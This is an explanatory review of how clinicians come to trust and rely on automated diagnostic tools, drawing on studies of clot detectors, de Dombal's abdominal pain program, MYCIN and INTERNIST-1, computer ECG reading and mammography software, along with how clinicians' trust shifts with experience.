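# Trust and reliance on automated diagnostic systems: how clinical workflows form around them and how disagreement disrupts them

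## What diagnostic tools do, and what it means to rely on them

Automated diagnostic tools are programs that take in a scan, a heart tracing or a patient's record and give a clinician a finding, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. With most tools, the clinician makes the final decision, so a tool's benefit depends on both its accuracy and how clinicians use its output.

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and order a CT scan. The radiologist reads the scan as clear, but software that analysed the same images highlights a likely clot in a small artery in the right lung.

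This is a disagreement, meaning that the tool's output differs from the clinician's own diagnosis. If the radiologist looks again, sees the clot and changes her report, she relies on the tool, meaning that she acts on its output. If she looks again and leaves the report unchanged, she overrides the tool. The hospital might also ask another radiologist to settle the matter, which is called arbitration. These steps take place within a workflow, the settled order of tasks, roles and handovers by which a clinic reaches a diagnosis. The workflow determines, for example, whether the software's mark appears before she starts reading or after she has signed the report.

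### Four places for a tool

In that case the software gave a second opinion. Hospitals can use much the same software at other points in the workflow, and the clinician's job depends on which point they choose.

Some software analyses scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones up the queue, so that the radiologist opens a scan with a likely clot before a routine follow-up. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the US device regulator's database of product types, defines such software as an aid to prioritising time-sensitive cases. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter for manufacturers, stresses that these devices only flag and prioritise patients and are not for detecting or diagnosing disease. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes the whole diagnosis. But prioritising and diagnosing are less separate than the regulation suggests, since a radiologist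 who sees that a scan has been moved up can guess that the software found something suspicious.

A tool can also mark findings while the clinician reads. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a review of software that finds small growths in the lung, distinguishes this "concurrent" use from second-reader use, where the radiologist reads the image unaided, then checks the marks for anything she missed. Either way, she has to search the whole image and judge each mark, but only the unaided reading shows what she thought before she saw the marks.

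In breast screening, the second opinion is more formal, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (2025), a study of 306,839 mammograms, tested arrangements in which software replaces the second radiologist only when its result matches the first radiologist's. When the two differ, a second human reads the case as before. In a more cautious version, the software replaces the second radiologist only when neither its result nor the first radiologist's calls for recalling the woman for more tests.

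Finally, a tool can decide alone. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) motivates this by noting that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal ones. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reported that the company Vara won European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms without direct review by a radiologist. Clinicians then read the mammograms that the software does not clear. They cannot disagree with it about the ones it does clear, because they have not formed a diagnosis of their own. An error in those is found only if somebody audits the files or the woman falls ill.

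The word "triage" causes confusion because it is used in two ways. The FDA uses it to mean deciding the order in which scans are read. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of thirteen publications, uses it to mean letting software determine how many humans, if any, read an examination.

Some newer products don't fit neatly into any of the four places. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read, a tool from the company Aidoc that writes preliminary report text for chest X-rays. A radiologist who starts from this draft is editing a diagnosis as well as making one.

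*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or a triage tool. However, 18 of its 21 studies looked back at old cases, and none measured whether patients did better.

### How often the tool is right

How seriously the radiologist should take the highlighted artery depends on how often such marks are correct. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, ran Aidoc's clot detector over the scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch academic hospital. Radiologists had originally read those scans without software. Where software and report differed, two readers went back to the images, and a third decided if those two could not agree. The software's results came out like this:

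| | Clot present | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the scan | 694 | 2 | 696 |
| Software did not flag it | 23 | 2,597 | 2,620 |
| Total | 717 | 2,599 | 3,316 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags (694 of 717, or 96.8%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (2,597 of 2,599, or 99.9%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct (694 of 696, or 99.7%). The radiologists missed 60 clots in their reports and reported nine that were not there.

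The radiologist in the opening case needs to know how often the software is right when it contradicts her. None of these numbers quite measures that, because most flags fall on clots she would have found anyway. At the Dutch hospital, the software flagged about 62 scans that a radiologist had called clear, and 60 of those held a clot, so she should change her report.

At another site the answer would have been nearly the opposite. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the same product on 1,202 patients, in which its sensitivity was 92.6% and its specificity 95.8%. Those rates imply about 43 false alarms in 219 flags, a positive predictive value of 80%. The radiologists there raised only about nine false alarms, so at least 34 of the software's were on scans they had correctly called clear. The software also found 19 clots that the radiologists had missed. When it flagged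 a scan that they had called clear, it was therefore wrong roughly two times in three.

Some of the gap may come from how each team determined which patients had clots, and from the share of patients who had them (21.6% against 15.8%). The Dutch team did not re-examine scans on which the software and the radiologist agreed, so the table omits any clot that both missed and makes both look somewhat more accurate than they were.

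Positive predictive value also falls as a condition gets rarer, even if the software stays the same. If a tool with the earlier evaluation's sensitivity and specificity screened 10,000 people, 1% of whom had a clot, it would flag about 93 people with clots and about 416 without, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance can be observed in behaviour, since the radiologist either amends her report or does not. Trust is harder to observe. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is a review from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the machine, as with the radiologist, who can inspect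 the highlighted artery but not the computation that selected it.

In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about a machine shape how much they trust it, and trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it. Whether they act on that intention also depends on their workload, their self-confidence and how much time they have. A radiologist may trust the clot detector but not rely on it because its result arrives too late. Or she may distrust it and follow it anyway, perhaps because her hospital makes her explain every flag she dismisses.

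Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well trust matches a machine's real abilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that might have helped them. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function, which matters for a clot detector. Chrysostomou (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection*, reported that one such program caught 97.6% of clots in the arteries nearest the heart but only 80.5% of those further out. Radiology residents caught 95.1% of the clots further out, though the gap between them and the program could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If those figures hold, a scan without a flag is good evidence that the large arteries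 are free of clots, but much weaker evidence that the small ones are.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways that the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who work alongside the machine. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that these often arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is, as in the 1% example above.

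Philosophers have argued over whether "trust" is the right word. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, says that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but he does not trust her the way a patient trusts the GP who has looked after him for 15 years. On some accounts the difference is the GP's goodwill towards her patient. On others it is that she has taken on an obligation and would deserve blame for failing to meet it. Software has no motives and cannot sensibly be blamed, so Hatherley concludes that it can only be reliable. Hatherley worries that if tools outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something that cannot return their trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, agrees that AI qualifies only for "rational" trust, which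 is not really trust.

Mainz, in *Medical AI* (2024), replies that at least one philosophical account allows for trustworthy AI, that people mostly care about reliability anyway, and that trusting someone does not in itself create obligations. *Intentional machines* (2022) disputes the point about motives, arguing that AI systems carry intentions in a technically mediated form. An international panel, in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), agreed on a less demanding definition, in which trusting a medical AI means giving it discretionary power over a particular task. By that definition, a screening programme that lets software clear mammograms that no human reads trusts it a good deal, while a radiologist who checks every flag hardly trusts it at all.

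Much of this disagreement is about what the word "trust" means. To study what clinicians do, it is enough to define trust as the attitude that leads someone to rely on a tool they cannot fully check. Hatherley's point about blame holds whichever definition is used, however, because if software cannot be held responsible for a missed clot, someone else must be. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) start from this point in *Before and beyond trust*. They want governments to stop coaxing the public into trust and instead back reliance with enforceable law. They note that English law seemed to protect technology companies and leave clinicians responsible for defects in the systems they used.

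### Why agreement is a poor measure

If reliance is behaviour, we can measure it by counting how often clinicians go along with the tool, but that count does not show whether they were right to. Suppose a clot detector is right on 90 of 100 scans. One radiologist rejects only the ten wrong results. Her colleague rejects ten correct results and accepts every wrong one. Both agree with the software 90% of the time, but she files 100 correct reports and her colleague files 80.

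Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and make the same objection to agreement rates. They extend it to switching rates, which record how often people change their first answer after seeing the tool's. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on two things together, the correctness of the output and the clinician's response to it:

| | Clinician accepts the output | Clinician rejects the output |
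|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

This table doesn't show what the person thought before seeing the tool's advice. A radiologist who had already spotted the clot counts as accepting a correct flag, even though she didn't rely on it. About half of the experiments therefore use a stricter pair of measures that cover only cases where the person's first answer and the tool's advice differ and one of them is correct. These measures record how often people switch when they start out wrong and the tool is right, and how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the tool is wrong.

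Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they offer little direct evidence about radiologists. These measures are also hard to use in a hospital. They require an initial answer recorded before the radiologist sees the software's marks, and a radiologist who reads with the marks already on screen never gives one. They also require the correct diagnosis, which hospitals often learn late or never. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT* (2024) compared software with radiologists' reports on scans taken for other reasons. Seven of the software's flags were at first counted as false alarms, but when the researchers reviewed the images, they found that three were real clots. Under the original count, if a radiologist had dismissed those three flags, each dismissal would have counted as an appropriate override.

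A clinic has to decide how to handle disagreements between a physician and a diagnostic tool before anyone knows which was right. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, ask how hospitals can introduce these tools without disrupting workflows that their staff already trust and rely on. They warn that a tool can defeat its own purpose, for instance by shifting the burden of proof onto the physician, unless it is clear what she should do when her diagnosis conflicts with the tool's and neither is plainly at fault.

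## How earlier diagnostic computers entered routine practice, or failed to

Hospitals have been trying to fit diagnostic computers into their workflows for more than fifty years. Some early tools were hardly used outside the universities that built them, while others became so ordinary that few clinicians think of them as computers. To understand which ones lasted, it helps to look less at accuracy than at what each tool required of the clinician, who paid for it, and whether anyone had shown that it helped before its use spread.

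### De Dombal's program for abdominal pain

Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds wrote a program to help surgeons decide whether to operate on patients who arrived at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. Such pain may be appendicitis, which needs surgery, or it may pass without treatment. The appendix can burst if surgeons wait too long, but operating too readily puts patients through surgery they did not need.

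The clinician filled in a form with the patient's history and the findings of the physical examination. The program then used Bayes' theorem to give a probability for each of seven diagnoses. For each disease, it took the share of such patients who have the disease and multiplied it by the share of people with the disease who show each finding:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

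It then scaled the results so that they added up to 100%. In an early series of Leeds patients, 28% had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no serious cause. Using invented rates, suppose a patient has one finding that occurs in 70% of people with appendicitis and 20% of people with non-specific pain, and another that occurs in 60% and 15%. Appendicitis scores 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.118, and non-specific pain scores 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.015. If those are the only two candidates, the probability of appendicitis is 89%.

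In 1971 the team ran the program alongside the surgeons on 304 patients, without showing the surgeons its answers. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Hasman (1999), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, praised the team's thoroughness. For example, the team had also run the program on clinicians' estimates of how often each finding occurs, and it did significantly worse than with counts from real patients.

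The surgeons also improved during the trial. By the time it had enrolled 552 patients, the share of appendices that burst before the operation had fallen from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figures drifted back towards their old levels. Taking part seems to have helped, perhaps because of the forms or because the surgeons knew their performance was being tracked.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared a baseline period with a test period after computers were introduced at eight British hospitals, covering more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases in the baseline period and 65.3% in the test period. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and the rate of unnecessary operations fell by almost half. The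 death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

Besides installing a computer, the hospitals had doctors fill in structured forms, and some doctors received regular feedback on their performance. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided the doctors into groups to separate these effects. With forms alone, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With forms and a computer it reached 64.8%, and with feedback as well it was at least 68% in every hospital. By those figures, the forms contributed about 11 percentage points and the computer another eight.

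Others looked at the same evidence and credited the computer with almost none of the improvement. Sutton's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) attributed much of the effect to the forms and some to the feedback, and called for future work to focus on those. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) cites Friedman and Wyatt's reanalysis of the multicentre data, which split a 27% improvement after six months into 14% from the forms, 13% from the feedback and 1% from the computer's advice (the parts are rounded).

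Liu and colleagues themselves excluded the multicentre study from their review of how such tools affect patients, because it was not a randomised trial. They also objected that it was really eight studies with different protocols. They found only one randomised trial that qualified. It assigned 40 doctors to four groups:

| Doctor's support | Patients | Admitted to hospital | Appendicitis cases the doctor first diagnosed correctly |
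|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 42.8% | 28.4% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 38.2% | 42.4% |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 38.5% | 47.9% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 999 | 34.2% | 45.6% |

Adding the computer to the forms made no difference to admissions. But the trial was a weak test of the computer's advice, because doctors had it before making their diagnosis in only 39% of cases.

The "none" row is also somewhat suspect. Its figures, 689 admissions among 1,611 patients, match those Adams and colleagues gave for Whipps Cross, a London hospital, before the computer arrived. The other three rows add up exactly to that hospital's figures for the test period. So the trial appears to be a second report of data from one of the eight centres, and its "none" group appears to come from an earlier year. If so, the case for the forms also rests partly on a before-and-after comparison, though the comparison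 between forms alone and forms with a computer would still stand.

De Dombal disagreed that the computer was superfluous. In *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) followed 12,506 patients at two hospitals. They found that forms with computer feedback did better than forms alone, but that forms with a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as forms with live advice. Even on the developers' own evidence, then, a hospital could get the benefit without using a computer in each patient's diagnosis.

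### Why hospitals stopped using it

The program also performed poorly at other hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the clinicians were right in 65%.

One possible reason follows from Bayes' theorem. At Whipps Cross only about 6% of patients had appendicitis, and about 67% had non-specific pain. With those shares, the two findings in the example above give a 56% probability of appendicitis, down from 89%, so a program that still used the Leeds shares would greatly overestimate that probability. Hasman adds that doctors in different hospitals understood the terms on the form differently, which could make the program dangerous. Developers' enthusiasm may also have played a part. Liu and colleagues found that abdominal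 pain tools looked considerably more accurate when their own developers tested them.

The program's accuracy does not fully explain why doctors stopped using it, since few of them would have known how accurate it was locally. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that introduced it in 1987. Twelve months later, only two still used it routinely. Interviews with the people involved suggested that the reasons were consultants who did not support it, junior doctors who disliked it and too little clerical help.

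The clerical help mattered because, according to Hasman, the desktop version took five minutes of a clinician's time per case, far too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. In the multicentre study, research assistants operated the computer in about 30% of the cases where doctors were encouraged to use it. Grants and health authorities paid for the project. The hardware cost £2,500 per system, and in some hospitals a part-time assistant cost about £3,000 a year. Adams and colleagues estimated that national use would save the health service about £5 million a year in direct costs, but none of that money would go to the junior doctors who spent the five minutes on each case.

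Doctors who already felt sure of a diagnosis were also unlikely to consult a program, even when a second opinion could have helped. Hasman describes a study of another system, for treating fractures, in which trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues concluded that a paper checklist was likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer. The exact figure means little because it compares the price of a handheld computer, which can serve many patients, with the price of one sheet of paper. Still, the paper forms were the cheaper part of the package, and they may have produced most of the gain.

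### MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

De Dombal's program dealt with one complaint and a handful of diagnoses. American researchers in the 1970s were attempting the more ambitious task of writing down the reasoning of medical specialists.

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. Under one rule, if a patient had a bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was evidence of strength 0.7 for a type called *Bacteroides*. When another rule supported the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplied that rule's strength by the difference between 1 and the current total, then added the result to the total. A second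 rule of strength 0.4 would raise the total to 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.82.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN and to Stanford doctors. Eight outside specialists then judged the prescriptions without knowing who or what had written them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford faculty specialists. This was a strong result for a program of its time, though ten cases is a small test. No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use. Doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions at a terminal, often copying what was already in the patient's notes.

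INTERNIST-1 covered all of internal medicine. The physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople built it in Pittsburgh. Myers worked through case after case so that Pople could turn his reasoning into code. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that they began as "interlopers" on a government-maintained mainframe in Boston meant mainly for drug research.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as teaching exercises. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in these cases, the program found 25, the treating doctors found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35. Its developers judged it too unreliable for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or the order of symptoms, and it could not explain how it reached its answers.

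Randolph Miller, who had worked on INTERNIST-1 since he was a medical student, later decided that better accuracy would not have been enough. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that the early developers had misunderstood the doctor's role. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor who cannot solve a case hands it over to the program, answers its questions and waits for the diagnosis. She has seen the patient and can tell which findings matter and which are probably stray, but the program gives her no way to use most of what she knows. She is also badly placed to dispute the answer, because she took no part in the reasoning and can only accept or reject the conclusion.

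Their alternative was QMR, a redesign of INTERNIST-1 that *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes as much more interactive and under the user's control. A doctor could use it, for example, to look up the features of a disease or compare two diagnoses she was already considering.

The criticism is a persuasive account of what doctors disliked, but giving them control did not bring the programs into general use. QMR still required somebody to stop work, open it and enter the findings. When Miller (1994) reviewed the field in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, there was still no single diagnostic system in widespread use. Miller thought this familiar complaint was misleading because diagnostic systems as a group, many of them simple, were by then everywhere.

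### The electrocardiogram

Computer reading of the heart tracing, or electrocardiogram (ECG), is probably the best example of automated diagnosis entering routine practice. Researchers began programming computers to read ECGs around 1960, at first by sending the signal to a large central machine. From the late 1970s, manufacturers built the software into the recording machine. The nurse or technician attached the electrodes as usual, and the machine printed a line of text at the top of the tracing, such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke). The clinician did not have to enter any data or even decide to consult the software. Hospitals bought it as part of equipment they needed anyway.

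The first large independent comparison of ECG programs came after their printed interpretations had become routine. Willems, Abreu-Lima and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases in which other evidence had settled the diagnosis. The typical program classified 69.7% correctly and the typical cardiologist 76.3%. The programs' accuracy was respectable, and many of the doctors who read ECGs are not cardiologists. But these results do not show that the printed interpretations improved patients' outcomes.

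*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) examined how a computer's interpretation of an ECG affects the doctors who read it. Thirty trainee doctors each read ten ECGs, half with the computer's interpretation and half without.

| | Findings correct without the text | Findings correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| All ECGs | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
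| Computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The text improved accuracy on average. Accuracy fell when the computer was wrong, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). There was stronger evidence of over-reliance in how often the doctors made the same mistake as the computer, which was 67.7% of the time when they could see the text and 34.6% when they could not. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, correctly lists this experiment among those in which computer interpretation improved accuracy, but leaves out the over-reliance that gave the experiment its title.

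Doctors also sometimes fail to correct computer errors when treating real patients. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, reviewed 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients, the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. Thirty-nine patients received unnecessary treatment, including drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the computer's error.

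More recent evidence from Sweden suggests that the software had become more accurate than in the American study, but doctors appear no better at catching its errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) covered 988 primary care patients whom a computer had labelled with atrial fibrillation or the related rhythm atrial flutter. The label was wrong for 89 of them, giving a positive predictive value of 91%, compared with 81% of the tracings in the American study. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need, which can cause serious bleeding. The researchers inferred the doctors' judgments from patient records, so doctors may have noticed a few of the "uncorrected" errors without writing them down.

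The software can also miss disease. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2021) cites a test on 200 ECGs from ambulances, half of them from patients with a major heart attack that calls for urgent treatment. The computer raised no false alarms but identified only 58 of the 100 heart attacks. For the missed cases, one of its most common statements was that the data were too poor to interpret. Crews that treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, rather than a reason to look harder, will take some patients to the wrong place.

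Such mistakes remain common enough that Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) devoted a paper to them, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. Hospitals have nevertheless kept the printed text, presumably because it is usually right, costs almost nothing to produce, and requires no effort to receive.

### Software for reading mammograms

The first generation of mammography software added work for radiologists, but it spread in the United States anyway. The FDA approved the first such product, ImageChecker, in 1998. Radiologists read each mammogram first, then switched on the software's marks and looked at those places again. Early versions put roughly two marks on a typical normal examination, and only about four women in a thousand had a detectable cancer, so radiologists had to dismiss several hundred false marks for each one that might indicate a cancer.

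The early evidence was encouraging but limited. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, read 12,860 mammograms first without the computer's marks and then with them. They found 41 cancers on the first reading and another eight after seeing the marks, an increase of 19.5%. The share of women they recalled for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. However, the study had no comparison group, and radiologists who know they will take a second look may be less careful on the first.

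In 2001, three years after computer-aided detection software was approved, American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased what it paid for using the software. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

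Fenton, Taplin and colleagues published the first large study of computer-aided detection in ordinary practice, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007). They used records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven centres started using the software during that time, and the team compared their results before and after the change, and with those of the 36 centres that never adopted it. At the seven centres, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more healthy women recalled for every thousand screened. Biopsies rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking sensitivity and specificity together, the radiologists had become less accurate.

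Defenders of the software had some reasonable objections. Only seven centres had adopted it, their radiologists were still learning to use it, and it was reading film, which digital mammography was about to replace. The study by Lehman and colleagues answers most of this. It covered 2003 to 2009, when the software was familiar, and compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with it and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 centres:

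| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

There were no longer extra false alarms, but there was no sign of a benefit either. Centres had chosen whether to use the software, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. To partly address this, the team separately analysed 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software. They were less likely to catch a cancer when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The interval is wide and only just excludes no difference, so this is weak evidence of harm, but the result is hard to reconcile with the gain of nearly 20% that Freer and Ulissey had reported.

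In Britain, where two people already read each mammogram, the software could replace the second reader. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, tested this in a randomised trial of 31,057 women, about 28,000 of whom had their mammograms read both ways. In that group, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with software found 198, but the reader with software recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). This use of the software was more promising than the American one because it could save a radiologist's time. Britain nevertheless kept two human readers, and the United States kept paying for software that did not help radiologists reading alone find more cancers.

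Lehman and colleagues put the American cost of computer-aided detection in mammography at more than $400 million a year. Their results did not lead centres to drop the software. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States, 2008 to 2016* (Keen, Keen and Keen, 2018) found that more than nine in ten digital mammography centres had it in 2016, about the same share as in 2008.

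The fee explains much of this. Once a centre had bought the software, each examination brought in money and cost almost nothing, so switching it off meant losing income. From 2017 new billing codes began to fold the software into the general fee for a mammogram, which ended the extra payment for using it but gave centres no reason to remove it. By then it was also part of the routine, as radiologists had trained with it and suppliers sold it with the equipment. A radiologist who stopped using it might also have worried about having to explain herself if she missed a cancer it would have marked, while leaving it on carried no comparable risk.

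### Use and usefulness

| Tool | Extra work for the clinician | Who paid | Evidence before wide use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain program | A form and about five minutes at a computer | Grants and health authorities | Large gains, with the cause in dispute | Patchy and mostly brief |
| MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 | A long session at a terminal | Research funders | Small tests on selected cases | None |
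| ECG interpretation | None | Hospitals, as part of the machine | Little on whether patients benefited | Nearly universal |
| Mammography software | A second look at each marked spot | Insurers, for each examination | Small studies without a separate comparison group | Nearly universal in the US |

In these four well-known cases, use followed convenience and payment much more closely than evidence of benefit, though four cases cannot establish a general rule. Clinicians kept the tool that required no effort from them and the one that brought in a fee. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool should therefore not take its popularity elsewhere as a sign that it helps patients. An abandoned tool may also have been useful, and several of the hospitals that gave up de Dombal's program might have done well to keep its forms.

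The way a tool reaches clinicians also affects who is exposed to its mistakes. In the multicentre study, doctors sometimes skipped the abdominal pain program because the diagnosis seemed obvious, so a wrong answer could mislead only those who chose to use it. An ECG machine prints its interpretation for every doctor, so a wrong one can also mislead those who would have read the tracing correctly without it.

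## How clinicians' trust changes with experience of a tool

A doctor who sees the same tool's output every day gets some idea of how often it is right. This experience can bring trust into line with the tool's real accuracy, but only if clinicians find out whether the tool was right, and often they don't.

### First expectations and early cases

Clinicians usually have an opinion of a tool before they use it, perhaps from the manufacturer's figures or from a colleague. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. People also don't seem to start out hostile to machines. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather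 than a person, although they tended to give all advice too little weight.

Early cases then change the opinion. Suppose a radiologist expects 70% of a clot detector's flags to be correct, and holds this view about as firmly as if she had already seen 7 correct flags and 3 wrong ones. She then checks 20 real flags and finds that 17 were correct. To update her estimate, she adds the real flags to the imaginary ones:

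(7 + 17) / (10 + 20) = 24/30 = 0.80

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem again, this time to estimate the tool's reliability instead of the patient's chance of disease. The new estimate falls between the 70% she expected and the 85% she observed. If her first view had been as firm as one based on 70 correct flags and 30 wrong ones, the same 20 cases would have moved her estimate only to about 73%.

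After only twenty flags, the tool's true reliability could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.9. If most of those flags marked large, obvious clots, she has also learned little about how far to trust a flag on a small artery.

### When her own opinion is the yardstick

The calculation assumes that the radiologist learns which flags were correct. For lung clots, the CT scan is the standard test, so there is often no better test to check it against. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. If she dismisses a flag, the patient may go home without further tests, and she will hear about a missed clot only if he comes back.

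So she may judge the flag by whether she agrees with it. Here is what that does to the same 20 flags, 17 of which were correct:

| How she judges each flag | Counted as correct | Counted as wrong | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the patient's true diagnosis | 17 | 3 | 0.80 |
| By her own reading, which misses four of the clots | 13 | 7 | 0.67 |
| By her own reading, after the flag has swayed her every time | 20 | 0 | 0.90 |

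In the second row, her trust falls although the tool did better than she expected. The tool could have helped her most with the four clots she missed, but she counts all four against it. In the third row, she trusts it too much because she no longer has an independent opinion to check it against. More cases would not correct either mistake, because she would keep counting them the same way.

Experimental evidence suggests that people judge advisers partly by how often the advisers agree with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied an adviser's accuracy separately from how often the adviser agreed with the participant. When participants did not learn the correct answers, the trust they reported depended on agreement and not on accuracy. The changes in their confidence after receiving advice reflected both, so they had picked up some information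 about accuracy that did not show in their reported trust. When they learned the correct answers, both accuracy and agreement affected their trust.

Clinicians can also check a tool by looking at its reasons, but this can make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool called AICare with kidney specialists and obstetricians, who could compare the evidence behind its predictions with their own intuitions. They rated their trust in the tool at 5.18 out of 7 and said they built that trust by checking. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly when they used it, but their diagnostic accuracy did not.

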